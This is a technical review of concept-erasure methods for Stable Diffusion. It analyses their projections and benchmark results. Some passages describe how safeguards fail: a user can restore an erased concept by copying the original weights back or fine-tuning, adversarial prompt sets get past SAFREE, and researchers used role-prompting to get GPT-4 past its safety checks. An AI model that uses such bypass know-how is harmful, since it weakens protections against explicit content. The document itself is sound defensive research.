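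They describe this as adding a component, but the formula can only enlarge one that is already there, so both prompts must have had some component along u. The model may associate sunflowers and villages with Van Gogh, or u may contain the part that all embeddings share, as it would if the embeddings were not centred. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In the earlier worked example, u lay mostly along the common axis, so c = 1 would turn the neutral prompt (10, 0, 2) into about (19.2, 2.75, 2), which gives it nearly the concept component of a real concept prompt.

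### Adding more reference pictures

To cover more of a painter's work, Chen and colleagues compare further paintings with one reference painting. An image network turns each painting into a feature vector. If the cosine similarity between a painting's vector and the reference vector exceeds a threshold, the program learns a new word from that painting, computes the word's direction u₂, and multiplies the existing projection by I − u₂u₂ᵀ. They give no value for the threshold.

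The rule seems to work against its purpose of finding missing parts of a style. The paintings that differ most from the first should add the most to the subspace, but they fall below the threshold, so the rule favours near-repetitions. A threshold does make sense as a safeguard against pictures that don't show the concept at all.

*SuMa* (2025) describes another way to find additional directions. Its first stage removes the concept from the model with an existing erasure method, then repeatedly runs textual inversion on the edited model. The resulting words represent what the first removal missed, so they are more likely to supply missing directions than words learned from similar paintings.

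When given several Monet paintings, SAFER left no visible trace of his style in the published examples, even for the prompt "impression sunrise". Chen and colleagues show this only through example images, and they don't report how much each added painting harms other styles.

### Why multiplying projections is not enough

Multiplying the projections P₁ and P₂ removes everything in the span of u₁ and u₂ only if the two vectors are at right angles. For example, suppose u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. When P₁P₂ is applied to u₁, P₂ acts first and gives (0.75, −0.43). P₁ then removes the first coordinate, which leaves (0, −0.43). A projection off the joint span would leave nothing, because u₁ and u₂ span the whole plane.

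The product removes u₂ completely, and a lemma in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) implies that it completely removes no other direction in the plane. Reversing the order would remove u₁ completely and leave 0.43 of u₂. The amount of a concept that remains therefore depends on the order in which the program processes the paintings.

Nearly parallel directions cause more trouble than this example suggests. At an angle of 10 degrees, only 0.17 of u₁ remains, but a vector in the same plane at right angles to u₂ keeps 98% of its length. That vector represents the difference between the two estimates, which is what the second painting was supposed to contribute. This may often happen in SAFER, because the similarity threshold selects paintings that resemble each other, and anything their embeddings share would pull the estimated directions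 together.

The remedy is to put all the directions into one matrix and orthonormalise them before projecting. In the 60-degree example, subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁ leaves (0, 0.87), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length one. With u₁ and this new vector as the columns of V, the matrix I − VVᵀ removes the entire span, regardless of the order of the paintings. *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* (2023) makes essentially the same correction in a statistics problem by projecting a new vector into the remaining subspace before computing the next projection.

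Another option is to remove the previous directions before estimating each new one. *Null It Out* (2020), which removes protected attributes from text representations, fits each classifier to data after applying the earlier projections. Under certain training conditions, the new direction is then orthogonal to the old ones and the product of the projections is valid. The published algorithm still computes the joint projection explicitly in case those conditions fail. SAFER could similarly apply the current P to the second painting's prompt embeddings before running SVD on them.

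Neither remedy shows whether a second direction is worth removing. If two unit vectors are 10 degrees apart, SVD gives squared singular values of 1.98 and 0.02. The second direction comes from a small difference between two estimates, which could reflect noise or the subject of one painting. Removing it in full may erase more of the style, but it also removes that direction from every other prompt. A cutoff on the singular values would at least make the choice of which directions to remove explicit.

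Chen and colleagues use the same uncorrected product to erase two concepts at once, such as Picasso's style and cats. Both concepts disappear in their examples, so the remainder may be too weak to see in those cases.

### Is the first component the style or the mean?

Removing the first singular component erased Van Gogh's style and removing the second did not, but this doesn't settle the question, because a direction made up mostly of the common part could produce the same result. A better control would compute the leading direction from prompts that name no painter and remove it from the Van Gogh prompts. If the style still vanished, the common part would be responsible. The angle between the first components for Van Gogh and for airplanes would also help, since the two should be nearly parallel if the common part dominates both. Chen and colleagues report neither the control nor the angle.

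Their scores for whole styles are more informative. Chen and colleagues use an image network from *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained it on about 512,000 pictures with style labels to give similar vectors to pictures in the same style. For each generated image, Chen and colleagues find the most similar real painting in the relevant style, and they average these similarities.

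| Erased style | Similarity to erased style, before and after | Similarity for other styles, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 → 0.30 | 0.68 → 0.48 |
| Picasso | 0.71 → 0.33 | 0.72 → 0.63 |
| Monet | 0.69 → 0.40 | 0.72 → 0.68 |

The directions SAFER removes contain a good deal that is specific to the painter, though they may contain other things too. When Van Gogh's style is erased, it loses about three times as much as the other styles, and when Monet's is erased, it loses about seven times as much. If SAFER removed only what all prompts share, we would expect roughly equal losses for all painters.

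### How much damage other concepts suffer

Chen and colleagues conclude from these scores that SAFER interferes minimally with other styles. That is fair for the Monet result but not for the Van Gogh result. If an image that has lost the relevant style scores roughly 0.30, then the other styles' drop from 0.68 to 0.48 is about half the drop expected from losing them completely.

Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. These thresholds are only a rough guide here, because they apply to the similarity between one image and the average of an artist's paintings, while SAFER's score uses the closest painting. The network also makes mistakes, such as often confusing Monet with Sisley.

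SAFER still compares well with the other methods in the table. It has the lowest score for the erased style in all three cases. For Van Gogh, only UCE (0.53) and SPM (0.52), another fine-tuning method, preserve other styles better, but they leave much more of Van Gogh's style (0.60 and 0.55).

The object test follows the protocol from *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues make a separate edited model for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With each model, they generate 200 images of the erased class and 200 of each of the nine others, and test three synonyms, such as "jet" for "airplane". CLIP then classifies the images. They reprint the earlier results for the other methods and add their own.

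| Model | Erased class recognised | Synonyms recognised | Retained classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| SAFER | 8.20% | 7.99% | 91.14% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |
| UCE | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |

SAFER and MACE are effectively tied on the erased class, since they differ by about six images in 2,000. SAFER does better on synonyms, which makes sense because its edit acts on a direction regardless of which word produced it.

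The last column shows that CLIP fails to recognise more of the retained images after erasure. The share rises from 1.4% to 8.9% with SAFER, but only to 2.7% with MACE. Lu and colleagues combine the three results into a harmonic mean, which Chen and colleagues leave out. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is 91.6% for SAFER and 92.7% for MACE.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. Erasing airplanes or automobiles leaves retained accuracy at about 96%, while erasing cats reduces it to 86.36%. Six of the ten classes are animals, so erasing "cat" may well remove something that the other animals need. Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that non-target classes "remain unaffected". They also criticise UCE for interfering with other categories, although UCE preserves them better than SAFER does.

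One likely reason for the difference is that MACE's formula includes a term that keeps the keys and values for other text close to their original values, whereas SAFER computes P from the target concept alone. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* gives a more general explanation, which is that weight-editing methods add a correction to the weights. According to its analysis, a model's overall ability to generate images depends on the angles between neurons, which are the rows of the weight matrices. Folding in P subtracts a multiple of u from each row, which changes those angles.

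For nudity, Chen and colleagues used only the I2P prompts with a nudity level above 70. NudeNet made 376 detections in the unedited model's images, 29 in MACE's and 22 in SAFER's. Sixteen of SAFER's 22 were armpits, bellies and feet. The nudity table has no score for ordinary prompts, so any damage this edit does to their images is unknown.

### Can a user undo the edit?

Chen and colleagues claim that folding P into the weights makes the erasure hard to bypass "even for users with full access to the model parameters". This does remove the easiest bypass, since the code no longer has a separate projection step to skip.

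The original v1.4 weights are public, however, so anyone can restore the edited model exactly by copying the old key and value matrices back into it, which takes a few lines of code.

Suppose instead that a company edits a private model and releases only the edited version. A user can still find u by looking for a direction that every edited key and value matrix maps to zero. But the edited file no longer contains W u for each original matrix W, which is that matrix's response to the direction.

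Removing a direction takes little information out of the model. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and the missing vectors for all their key and value matrices total about 25,000 numbers for each removed direction, in a denoiser with about 860 million parameters. A user with a few pictures of the concept could try to relearn the missing vectors through ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report no test of this, so their claim about users with full access has no experimental support.

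They also contrast SAFER with MACE, which they group with methods that users can bypass by removing added modules. But Lu and colleagues also merge MACE's trained modules into the key and value matrices, so users have no separate module to remove there either.

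## Suppressing concept components token by token

SAFER applies one fixed projection to every token embedding of every prompt. SuppressEOT, SAFREE and CE-SDWV compute part of their edit from the prompt, so the edit can differ between prompts or tokens. In SuppressEOT the user names the unwanted word, while SAFREE uses a distance test to pick the tokens to edit. CE-SDWV edits every token and compares it with thousands of example vectors for the concept. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and come from each method's own paper.

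### Shrinking the largest components of one prompt

SuppressEOT is for a user who types "a man without glasses" and gets a man with glasses. Li and colleagues take the token embedding of the unwanted word and all the EOT vectors of the same prompt, and put them into one matrix. For this prompt the matrix holds 73 vectors. They apply SVD and replace each singular value σ with

σ̂ = e^(−σ) · σ

Then they multiply the factors back together and replace the old vectors in the prompt with the new ones. The start token and the other words stay the same.

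The rule comes from an image-denoising method that treats small singular values as noise and shrinks them the most. Li and colleagues instead shrink the largest values the most, because they expect the largest components of this matrix to carry the unwanted word. In their example images, zeroing the two largest singular values removed glasses or a beard, while zeroing the 70 smallest did not.

The weighting they call "soft" shrinks large singular values severely. A singular value of 0.1 only falls to 0.09, while 5 becomes 0.03 and 10 becomes 0.0005. The formula never returns more than 0.37, so no edited vector can be longer than that, whatever its original length.

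The strength of this suppression depends on the size of the original vectors. Li and colleagues also have a reverse rule for strengthening an object, which multiplies each singular value by 1.2 · e^(0.001σ). That exponent only matters much if singular values reach the hundreds, in which case the suppression rule comes close to setting the whole matrix to zero. The detection scores are compatible with this. For "a man without glasses", the average score for glasses is 0.107 with the SVD method and 0.084 when the same vectors are set to zero.

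The user has to specify which word to suppress because nothing in the matrix marks "glasses" as the unwanted part. The EOT vectors summarise the whole prompt, including "man", and adding one word vector to 72 near-copies of that summary hardly changes the leading components. The program edits the chosen word's vector along with the EOT vectors. It uses the choice again in a second step, when it adjusts the text embedding by gradient descent during the first 20 denoising steps. One loss pushes the unwanted word's attention map away from its original state, and another keeps the other words' maps close to theirs.

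Most of the suppression comes from the second step. Li and colleagues suppressed one object in each of 100 MS-COCO captions. The average detection score for that object was 0.451 without an edit, 0.367 after the singular-value weighting alone, and 0.132 after both steps. The optimisation takes about half a minute per image.

Li and colleagues say that the prompt must mention the unwanted content explicitly. Even then, the content is harder to suppress in long prompts. When Li and colleagues set the vectors for "glasses" and the EOT tokens to zero, the score for glasses was 0.084, but it rose to 0.393 with eight descriptive words added to the end of the prompt and to 0.455 with sixteen. The added words come after "glasses", so they absorb some of its meaning, and the edit doesn't change them.

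### Masking tokens by their distance from the concept

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, let the program choose the tokens. The operator describes the target concept once, with a few phrases such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix C, and the projection onto their span is

P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

Chuang and colleagues used the same construction in their plain projection for debiasing, and here too the span includes whatever all embeddings share.

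To test token i, the program averages all the other token embeddings of the prompt and measures how far this average, p̄₋ᵢ, lies from the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) p̄₋ᵢ‖

If removing token i moves the average farther from the subspace, then token i was pulling it closer. The program flags the token if dᵢ exceeds the mean of the other tokens' distances by more than 1%.

For example, let the concept subspace be the horizontal axis of a plane, so that a point's distance from it is the point's height. Three tokens are at (0, 1) and a fourth is at (3, 0). The average of the remaining tokens has a height of 1 if the fourth is left out, and 0.67 if any one of the others is left out. The program therefore flags only the fourth token, which is the only one in the concept subspace.

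However, the test only compares the distances with each other. If all four tokens were at (3, 0), the distances would be equal and the program would flag no tokens, even though the whole prompt lies in the subspace.

The effect of the 1% threshold also depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that the parts of the tokens outside the subspace all point the same way. Then, in a prompt of n tokens, the program flags a token if its outside part is shorter than 1.02 − 0.01n times the average. The cutoff is 52% of the average with 50 tokens, but 92% with 10, and ordinary variation could easily put harmless words below 92%. Yoon and colleagues used the 1% threshold in all their experiments and present this as a sign of robustness, but testing a single value doesn't show how sensitive the results are to the threshold.

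The formula works especially poorly for the EOT vectors because leaving out one of 72 near-copies barely changes the average. The program would therefore rarely flag an EOT vector, even if all 72 carried the concept. If the mask covers only the words, the EOT vectors also keep any information about the concept they contain.

The program replaces each flagged token embedding p with

p_new = P_I (I − P_C) p

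and leaves the others alone. P_I projects onto the span of the leave-one-out averages, which is the same as the span of the prompt's own token embeddings. Yoon and colleagues add it because replacing a token with something foreign to the prompt lowers image quality.

They describe the result as orthogonal to the concept subspace, but the second projection can bring part of the concept back. Suppose the concept is again the horizontal axis and the prompt's embeddings all lie on the diagonal. The first projection changes the token embedding (1, 1) to (0, 1), which has no concept component. The second projects that onto the diagonal, giving (0.5, 0.5), which has half of the original concept component.

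The program also limits how many denoising steps use the edited embedding:

number of steps = round(10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_new)))

p and p_new stand for the whole prompt before and after the projections, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Yoon and colleagues intend the edit to be stronger for prompts that the projections change more. But the cosine can't be negative here, so the printed formula only gives values from 5 to 7. The remaining steps use the original embedding, which still contains the concept. SAFREE also weakens some low-frequency features inside the denoiser, so its results don't measure the text edit alone.

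SAFREE cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%. This is a good result for a method that picks out individual tokens, since many I2P prompts look innocent. On adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the share fell from 83.1% to 11.4%. SAFREE was less effective on two other adversarial sets, where the share fell from 98.7% to 38.4% (P4D) and from 95.7% to 58.5% (MMA-Diffusion). Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that much more implicit prompts, which lead to the concept through a chain of reasoning, can still get past SAFREE.

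An ablation suggests that choosing which tokens to edit matters more than how to edit them. Replacing flagged tokens with a null embedding instead of projecting them let 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts succeed, fewer than with any of the projection variants (58.5% to 59.8%). On P4D, fewer attacks succeeded against the full method (38.4%) than against null replacement (43.0%), and the full method's images stayed slightly closer to those of the unedited model.

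SAFREE also damages some retained concepts. When it was used to erase Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised the style in 35% of the relevant images, down from 95%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%. With UCE, accuracy on other artists was 98%, but GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the relevant images.

A different team also tested SAFREE, in a paper that proposes a competing method. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts the images from four sets of adversarial nudity prompts into safe, partial, fully explicit and irrelevant. Between 4.9% and 21.2% of SAFREE's images were fully explicit, depending on the set. Much of SAFREE's apparent success depends on how partial cases are counted. The paper counts them as successes, but counting them as failures gives a failure rate between 30% and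 51%.

### Building a vocabulary for the concept

CE-SDWV edits every token, so it doesn't need to find the right one to edit. Tu and colleagues posted the method in January 2025, revised it that September, and published a journal version in 2026. They argue that a few chosen words represent a concept poorly, so they build its subspace from a large vocabulary.

Tu and colleagues give GPT-4 the role of an expert in erasing harmful concepts because its safety checks interfere with collecting words for nudity. To get more contexts, they also insert vocabulary words before or after "man" or "woman" in GPT-4's sentences. One example sentence describes a shirtless man browsing in a bookstore, so the vocabulary covers bare chests in everyday settings as well as sexual content. This should help with implicit prompts, but it may also affect harmless pictures of beaches or boxers.

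The 4,769 vectors from these sentences form the rows of a matrix. Tu and colleagues apply SVD, keep only the five largest components, and multiply the factors back together. The result, R̂, still has 4,769 rows, but they all lie in a five-dimensional subspace.

The program edits a prompt's token embeddings one at a time. It appends each embedding c to R̂ as an extra row and applies SVD to the enlarged matrix R′. It then sets the five largest singular values to zero, multiplies the factors back together, and takes the new embedding from the row where c was.

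### Why component suppression is a projection

This procedure looks quite different from SAFER's projection, but it is almost the same operation. Write the enlarged matrix as

R′ = U Σ Vᵀ

and let U_k, Σ_k and V_k be the parts that belong to the k largest singular values. Setting these values to zero subtracts U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ from R′. The columns of V are orthonormal, so R′V_k = U_k Σ_k, and the subtracted part equals R′V_k V_kᵀ. What remains is

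R′ − R′V_k V_kᵀ = R′(I − V_k V_kᵀ)

This multiplies every row of R′ by the same matrix. For the row that holds the prompt's token, the result is

c′ = c(I − V_k V_kᵀ)

This is the orthogonal projection from the earlier sections, written for a row vector, except that V_k comes from a matrix that includes c, so the subspace depends slightly on the token.

The size of this dependence follows from

R′ᵀR′ = R̂ᵀR̂ + cᵀc

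The example vectors contribute the first term and the token contributes the second. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how subspaces respond to small changes, limits the rotation of the subspace to roughly ‖c‖²/σ_k², where σ_k is the smallest of the k singular values of R̂. Tu and colleagues print the bound with a difference of singular values in the denominator, but it should be a difference of their squares. Their measurement still supports the conclusion, since appending random tokens from I2P prompts to the matrix turned the leading singular vectors by only 0.0056 degrees on average.

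With that many example vectors, the program could compute V_k once and apply the same projection to every token, which would avoid running an SVD for each one. It could also fold the projection into the key and value matrices, as SAFER does. Tu and colleagues call the suppression "adaptive" because tokens that contain more of the concept change more, but this is true of any projection.

A fixed projection would also need less storage. Tu and colleagues report 0.004 GB per concept on UnlearnCanvas, where they use about 1,500 vectors for each object. At four bytes per number, 1,500 vectors take 4.6 MB, so they probably store the whole matrix. The ten directions they remove for an object would take about 31 kB.

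### How much of the concept disappears

Tu and colleagues compare the methods on I2P. In the table below, the third column leaves out armpits, bellies and feet.

| Method | All detections | Without armpits, bellies and feet | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 743 | 362 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| SuppressEOT | 316 | 166 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| MACE | 111 | 36 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| CE-SDWV | 84 | 22 | 13.66 | 30.80 |

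CE-SDWV has the fewest detections of any method compared, and its images fit their captions better than MACE's. Detections of male genitalia fell only from 7 to 6, though these counts are too small to conclude much from. The results for CE-SDWV also include the effect of a later optimisation of the tokens. Component suppression alone leaves 78 detections but raises the FID to 16.89, a noticeable effect on everyday images.

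The comparison with SuppressEOT is uneven. No user named a word to suppress in each I2P prompt, so Tu and colleagues automatically suppressed the token most similar to their nudity vectors. On MS-COCO captions, SuppressEOT's two quality scores are identical to the unedited model's, which suggests that Tu and colleagues didn't edit those captions. Suppressing a token in every caption would probably have worsened the scores.

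Newer papers report lower counts. *TEA* (2026), which fine-tunes the text encoder, reports 8 detections on I2P. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) subtracts a vector for the concept from the prompt's embedding, using the empty prompt as a neutral reference, and reports one instance of explicit content.

But counts from different papers aren't directly comparable. The unedited v1.4 has 743 detections in Tu and colleagues' table but 646 in *OrthoEraser* (2026). In *TEA* the total must be above 800, since the 8 remaining detections are less than 1% of it. The best methods can easily differ by less than these baseline counts do.

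On UnlearnCanvas, Tu and colleagues compare CE-SDWV with SuppressEOT and with methods that fine-tune the model, including SalUn and ESD. Each cell gives unlearning accuracy, in-domain retain accuracy and cross-domain retain accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Erasing styles (UA / IRA / CRA) | Erasing objects (UA / IRA / CRA) | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-SDWV | 96.04 / 98.62 / 98.23 | 90.90 / 99.02 / 99.41 | 28 s |
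| SuppressEOT | 56.90 / 94.68 / 84.31 | 23.25 / 95.57 / 82.71 | 95 s |
| SalUn | 86.26 / 90.39 / 95.08 | 86.91 / 96.35 / 99.59 | 667 s |
| ESD | 98.58 / 80.97 / 93.96 | 92.15 / 55.78 / 44.23 | 6,163 s |

CE-SDWV is the only method in the comparison that scores above 90% on all six measures. ESD erases slightly more but damages retained concepts far more, especially when the target is an object. CE-SDWV is also much faster, although most of the other methods' times come from the benchmark and may have been measured on different hardware.

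These scores probably overstate how well CE-SDWV would do on ordinary prompts. Tu and colleagues estimate the subspace from the same template that all the test prompts follow, so the estimated directions match the wording of the test. The scores don't measure how well those directions would work on a prompt such as "my cat, painted like a comic strip". I2P is better evidence on this point because real users wrote its prompts.

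### How many components to remove

Tu and colleagues repeated the nudity test with different numbers of components.

| Components removed (k) | Detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 13.52 | 30.88 |
| 3 | 243 | 13.56 | 30.87 |
| 5 | 84 | 13.66 | 30.80 |
| 7 | 78 | 13.78 | 30.51 |
| 9 | 62 | 14.21 | 30.43 |

They set k to five, since removing more barely reduces the detections but worsens both quality scores. This seems sensible, but they chose k on I2P, the benchmark they also used for the headline result of 84. That result would have been more convincing if they had chosen k on a separate set of prompts.

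The second and third components together account for a drop of 71 detections, but the fourth and fifth account for a drop of 159. The drops should shrink steadily if the largest components were the ones most closely tied to nudity, so some of the larger ones may instead represent other things that the sentences share, such as the presence of a person.

Most of the loss in CLIP score happens at the first component. The score falls from 31.34 to 30.88 at k = 1, and by only another 0.08 up to k = 5. We would expect this if the first direction were partly common to all prompts, since removing it would then affect every caption. But the later optimisation of the tokens also affects these scores, so we can't tell from the table whether this explanation is right.

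### How many example vectors to use

In another test, Tu and colleagues varied N, the number of example vectors in the matrix.

| Example vectors (N) | Detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93 | 15.89 | 30.25 |
| 100 | 101 | 15.83 | 30.12 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 13.93 | 30.42 |
| 3,000 | 99 | 13.84 | 30.70 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 13.82 | 30.69 |

The number of detections hardly depends on N, so even 50 vectors are enough to suppress nudity. But a larger N better preserves the quality of other images. Tu and colleagues say this is because a larger matrix represents the concept more accurately and so interferes less with everything else.

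The formula for component suppression suggests another explanation, though this is an inference the paper doesn't test. The sum of squares along each concept direction grows roughly in proportion to N, while the appended token always contributes the same ‖c‖². In a small matrix, the token may therefore outweigh the weakest concept directions.

Suppose all vectors have length one and the fifth direction accounts for 0.2% of the total sum of squares. With 50 example vectors, its sum of squares is 0.1. A prompt token with half of its squared length outside the concept subspace adds 0.5 in the direction of that half. SVD ranks that direction among the top five, so the program deletes the token's own meaning instead of the weakest concept direction. With 4,000 vectors, the fifth direction has a sum of squares of 8, so the token can't displace it.

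This would harm ordinary captions as well as prompts about nudity, which fits the higher FID at small N. It would also explain why detections stay low, since a token that has lost most of its meaning is unlikely to evoke nudity. Nearly all of the improvement would come between 100 and 2,000 vectors because more examples make little difference once the concept directions reliably rank highest.

A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by estimating V_k from 50 vectors and using it as a fixed projection, without appending the token. If the FID stayed near 15.9, the directions themselves would be the cause. If it fell to about 13.8, the cause would be the appended token, and a few dozen vectors might be enough to erase a concept.

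## Using gradient projection to repair images without restoring the concept

The denoiser was trained on embeddings that CLIP's text encoder produced from real captions, and an embedding that has lost five directions is unlike any of these. Tu and colleagues blame this mismatch for poor detail in retained concepts, such as badly drawn hands and clothes. Everyday images also get worse, as the higher FID after CE-SDWV's component suppression showed. The third stage of their method adjusts the suppressed tokens so that the denoiser responds to them more as it did to the originals, while trying to keep the concept out.

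### Matching the original prediction

For each prompt, the program keeps the original text embedding alongside the suppressed one. It runs the denoiser with both and penalises the difference between the two noise predictions:

L = E ‖ε_original − ε_suppressed‖²

The average covers denoising steps 30 to 50 of 50. Tu and colleagues choose late steps because early steps set a picture's outline and late steps fill in its details. By step 30, the suppressed tokens have already determined the layout. But Tu and colleagues also note that sexual organs take shape late, so the steps that can repair a hand can also bring back nudity.

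The loss is zero when the suppressed embedding equals the original, so ordinary gradient descent would tend to undo the suppression. Tu and colleagues therefore remove part of the gradient g before each update:

g⊥ = g − g B Bᵀ

The columns of B are an orthonormal basis for the estimated concept subspace. The formula is the orthogonal projection from the earlier sections, applied to a step instead of an embedding.

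### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a token has two coordinates, x for the concept and y for everything else, and suppression changes the token from (3, 2) to (0, 2). Suppose the denoiser's prediction is also two numbers, x for nudity and x + y for details elsewhere in the picture. The original token gives the prediction (3, 5), and the suppressed token gives (0, 2). The detail number falls from 5 to 2, even though the edit changed only x.

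The loss at the suppressed token is 3² + 3² = 18, and its gradient is (−12, −6). A plain descent step of size 0.1 moves the token to (1.2, 2.6), which contains some of the concept. The projection changes the gradient to (0, −6), so the same step moves the token to (0, 2.6). Repeating each kind of step until the token stops moving gives the last two rows of this table.

| Token | Position | Nudity | Detail |
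|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Suppressed | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| After plain descent | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| After projected descent | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |

Projected descent restores all the detail without restoring the nudity. It does this by moving y from its original value of 2 to 5, which makes up for the missing x. This doesn't recover lost information about the rest of the prompt. Suppression is itself a projection, so the original and suppressed embeddings differ only inside the concept subspace (y was 2 in both), and the projected steps can't reverse that difference.

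### How the concept can still return

This compensation is harmless only if the other directions have no effect on the concept. Suppose the estimated direction is slightly wrong and the nudity number is really x + 0.5y. The original token gives the prediction (4, 5), and the suppressed token gives (1, 2). Projected descent stops at y = 5.6, where the nudity number is 2.8. This restores 60% of the nudity that suppression removed, even though x stays at zero.

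The optimisation can restore the concept because the original prediction includes it, and the loss falls whenever the new prediction reproduces it. The projection blocks only changes within the estimated subspace, so if five directions capture nudity incompletely, the optimisation can strengthen the part they miss.

The tokens may also drift slightly back into the concept subspace if the program projects the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, as the equations suggest. Tu and colleagues use AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps don't point exactly along the gradient. Suppose the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient points along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. AdamW's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it points along (1, −1), which is not at right angles to the concept direction. Projecting the tokens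 again after each update would prevent this drift and take almost no extra computation.

### The three-way comparison

Tu and colleagues compared suppression alone with a plain and a projected version of the optimisation, all on v1.4.

| Version | Detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | 78 | 16.89 | 30.51 |
| Plain gradient | 134 | 13.72 | 30.98 |
| Projected gradient | 84 | 13.66 | 30.80 |

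The plain gradient adds 56 detections and the projected gradient adds 6, while the FID improves by about the same amount with both. This is good evidence for the projection, which removes only five of 768 dimensions from each token's gradient. Removing five random dimensions would be unlikely to make such a difference, so the estimated directions must carry much of the concept that the plain gradient restores.

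The CLIP score recovers less well. Suppression lowers it by 0.83 points from the unedited model's 31.34. The plain gradient restores 0.47 points and the projected gradient restores 0.29. How well an image matches an everyday caption therefore seems to depend partly on the protected directions.

The test is also fairly mild. Suppression removed 665 of the unedited model's 743 detections, and even the plain gradient brought back only 56 of them. Likely reasons are the late start and AdamW's step size of 0.001. If the program makes about twenty updates, no number in an embedding moves by much more than 0.02. The comparison doesn't cover a longer optimisation, which would give the concept more opportunity to return through directions outside the subspace.

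### What the optimisation changes, and what it costs

This stage uses a loss, gradients and an optimiser to update only the token embeddings of the current prompt. The weights of the text encoder and the denoiser stay fixed, and the program has to start again for each new prompt.

Gradient projection therefore adds computation to every image. Tu and colleagues don't report the extra time per image, and their 28 seconds is the time to erase one concept. An ordinary run of 50 steps with classifier-free guidance makes 100 noise predictions. One update at each of the last 20 steps would add 20 predictions for the original tokens and 20 backward passes to compute the gradients. A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two predictions, so the total would rise by roughly 60%. The backward passes also need extra memory.

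The third stage also prevents folding the suppression into the key and value matrices, as SAFER does with its projection, because this stage uses the denoiser's response to the original embedding. The program therefore has to keep the unedited weights and run them on the prompt whose concept it is meant to erase.

### The same projection in weight training

Methods that fine-tune the model also use gradient projection, but they protect the retained concepts' subspace instead of the target's. The reason lies in how a cross-attention layer computes a key, k = Wx, from a token embedding x. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to k, then

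gradient for W = δ xᵀ
gradient for x = Wᵀ δ

Every row of the weight gradient is a multiple of x, so training on a prompt changes W only along that prompt's token embeddings. Let P be the projection onto the span of the retained concepts' embeddings. Multiplying the weight gradient by I − P on the right gives an update that maps every embedding c in that span to zero:

δ xᵀ (I − P) c = 0

The key for c therefore stays the same, however much W changes for the target. CE-SDWV changes the embedding while keeping the weights fixed, so the embedding could move towards the target. Weight training keeps the embeddings fixed but risks changing how the layers respond to retained concepts.

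Tu and colleagues justify their projection by saying that if embeddings lie in a certain space, their gradients must too. The two formulas show that this is true of the gradient for W but not of the gradient for x, which is a combination of the rows of W. The mistake doesn't invalidate their method, because a projection can remove any vector's component in a subspace.

A milder version projects the gradient only when erasure and retention conflict. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, compute one gradient for erasing the target and another for retaining other concepts. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, they use the erasure gradient unchanged. Otherwise they subtract its component along the retention gradient, so that to first order the step doesn't increase the retention loss. Each step protects only one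 direction, computed from the retained examples in the current training batch.

They tested the rule by erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy, whom CLIP recognised in 93% of the original model's images. That fell to 60% after training with an ordinary penalty for damaging other concepts, and to 36% with the projection. The projection thus erased Snoopy much more completely, with slightly more damage to Mickey Mouse, whom CLIP recognised in 89% of images instead of 92%.

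### Erasing one concept after another

Protection matters more when erasure requests keep arriving. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) erased 12 styles one after another from the UnlearnCanvas model, starting each time from the weights left by the previous request, and did the same with 12 objects. They measured retention on 12 styles and 8 objects that they never erased, with five random seeds for each combination of object and style.

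Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat the target as a harmless substitute concept, worked well for the first request. Retention collapsed within a few more requests, and after 12 requests the model could no longer produce meaningful images. EraseDiff, a more recent fine-tuning method, deteriorated in the same way. Erasing all the concepts together from the original weights preserved far more, but it would mean repeating the whole process for every new request.

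Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift, the growing distance between the current weights θ and the original weights θ₀. They bound the change in the retention loss, to second order, by

‖∇L‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖ + ½ ‖H‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where ∇L and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives at θ₀. In a control experiment, erasing six concepts took 2,100 training steps in total whether they erased them one by one or together, and the one-by-one model still drifted further. So the number of steps doesn't explain the drift. The bound shows that a model close to its original weights will retain its abilities. It doesn't show that a distant model must lose them, because the direction of the change matters as well.

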